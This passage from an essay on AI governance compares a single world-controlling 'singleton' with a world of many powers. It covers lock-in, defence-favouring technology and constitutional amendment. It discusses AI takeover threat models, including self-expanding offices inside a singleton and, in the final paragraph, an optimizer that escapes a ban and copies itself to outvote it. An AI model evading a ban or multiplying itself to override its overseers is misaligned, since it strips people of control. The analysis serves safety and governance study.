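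A singleton could do harm without being cruel. A body strong enough to stop every new optimizer could also stop any newcomer with a better idea, as guilds and monopolies often have. If it imposed one culture on everyone and that culture adapted badly, nobody would have another to copy. Bostrom adds that the burden of extra bureaucracy might outweigh the benefits of coordination.

As a partial remedy, Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton could maintain many different societies inside itself. The Moores could then have their own town with its own rules, but only for as long as the singleton allowed it.

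### Selection inside a singleton

Even a good singleton would contain offices, machines and copies that compete for resources. Some might start to multiply for their own benefit, like the cancer cells in Millidge's comparison, and alignment would have to suppress them as an immune system suppresses cancer.

Suppose a thousandth of a world government's budget belongs to offices that care mainly about expanding, and that these offices grow two percentage points a year faster than the rest. After about 345 years they have half the budget. If auditors close down more than 2% of them each year, their share shrinks instead, as long as the auditors don't start expanding their own budgets.

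Selection between animals keeps their defences against cancer strong, an advantage a singleton would lack. Nearly every animal grows from a single cell, its tumours almost always die with it, and animals that control cancer poorly tend to leave fewer offspring. A singleton has no competitors to replace it if its defences weaken, so it would have to maintain them through foresight alone.

According to Carlsmith, some pessimists think that competition arises wherever there is variation and selection, so that ending it would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", with control at every level. He replies that it may be enough to limit a few kinds of competition, as governments already do in the economy. For example, the law lets bakeries compete to sell bread but forbids them to burn each other down. A singleton that allowed harmless competition would still have to notice when that competition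 began to reward something harmful.

A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a singleton would have to send representatives that could act on their own. Millidge expects the reliability of these representatives to determine how large a territory can stay united under one set of values. If a singleton expected their values to drift too far, it might prefer not to send them, leaving the territory to somebody else.

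A singleton that limits growth at home might meet a rival that doesn't. Assadi notes that the problem returns whenever civilizations from two planets meet, although life may be so rare that this never happens. A singleton could prepare by suppressing competition among its own members while expanding and arming as fast as an optimizer would, but building weapons would then use up much of what it had conserved by keeping the peace.

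### Keeping power distributed

These dangers have led some writers to prefer a world with many powers. *Superintelligence 17*, another summary from the same reading group, notes that people might deliberately choose such a world for safety. In the December 2025 keynote, Millidge argues that a singleton has no checks and balances, so nearly everything depends on giving it the right values. With many AI systems, it might be enough for their values to overlap. If nine out of ten systems, each with a different owner, wanted people to survive, those nine could protect people even if they agreed on little else.

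Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that inventors should focus on technologies that favour defence, and renewed the argument in January 2025. For example, better air filters can slow an epidemic, and software that is hard to hack protects its users from any attacker. These technologies make people safer without giving a central authority more power over them.

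Bostrom's conjecture about technology raises a difficulty for this plan, because if people eventually obtain every important capability, they will obtain the best weapons as well as the best shields. Developing shields first would make the intervening years safer, but it wouldn't change whether attack or defence has the advantage in the end. Developing them first could still matter a great deal if the early years decide who survives to claim territory. But defences that need few resources wouldn't stop an optimizer from taking whatever nobody had claimed.

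A designer might instead try to get the benefits of divided power inside a single system. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that effective groups have specialists and structured disagreement, and that AI reasoning systems should be designed to include conflict. A singleton built this way might notice its mistakes sooner, but internal critics that can only argue are a weaker check than independent agents that can refuse to obey.

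A divided world may not stay divided. Millidge suspects that a singleton is a state the world can enter but not leave. If a divided world had a 1% chance of becoming a singleton each century, it would have about an even chance of becoming one within 69 centuries. If singletons also had a 0.25% chance of breaking up each century, the world would spend about 80% of its time under one in the long run.

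### The debate over lock-in

*Lock-in* means fixing institutions or values so firmly that later generations can't change them. Advanced AI could make this possible for the first time, because machines that don't age and can correct errors in their stored values could enforce the same rules indefinitely. Assadi adds that people could reset a system that had drifted. A ban on pure optimizers might then last as long as it was needed.

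The same methods would also preserve mistakes. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson's observation that foragers often criticized how farmers lived, and farmers how industrial people lived. Hanson advises anyone tempted to reject their descendants' way of life to study it closely first. If foragers had been able to lock in their customs, there would have been no farming or industrial life to study.

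Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes a middle course called *viatopia*, a society that doesn't yet know where it wants to end up but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to find out. However, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people start work on them in advance. If a society postponed every decision, one group might take control in the meantime.

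Whether to wait before making institutions permanent depends on how fast people learn and how dangerous the delay is. Suppose institutions made permanent today would have a 60% chance of being good, and fifty years of reflection would raise that to 90%. If each year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk that somebody seizes permanent control, the chance of a good outcome after waiting is about 70%, so waiting is better. At 1% a year it falls to about 54%, and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good at about 0.8% a year.

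This comparison assumes that people could lock anything in today. Carlsmith calls that a substantial assumption, especially before technology has reached its limits, because a treaty would have to survive inventions its drafters couldn't foresee. He grants that if lasting commitments were possible and several rational powers remained, they would probably reach a bargain that avoided the worst waste.

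Institutions can last without being rigid. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's would take thousands of years to wear out, and Americans have since amended their constitution 27 times. A world constitution could make a few rules, including the ban on pure optimizers, hard but not impossible to change. It would need to decide early who could vote on amendments. If every copy of a machine had a vote, an optimizer that had escaped the ban could copy itself until it had enough votes to repeal the ban.
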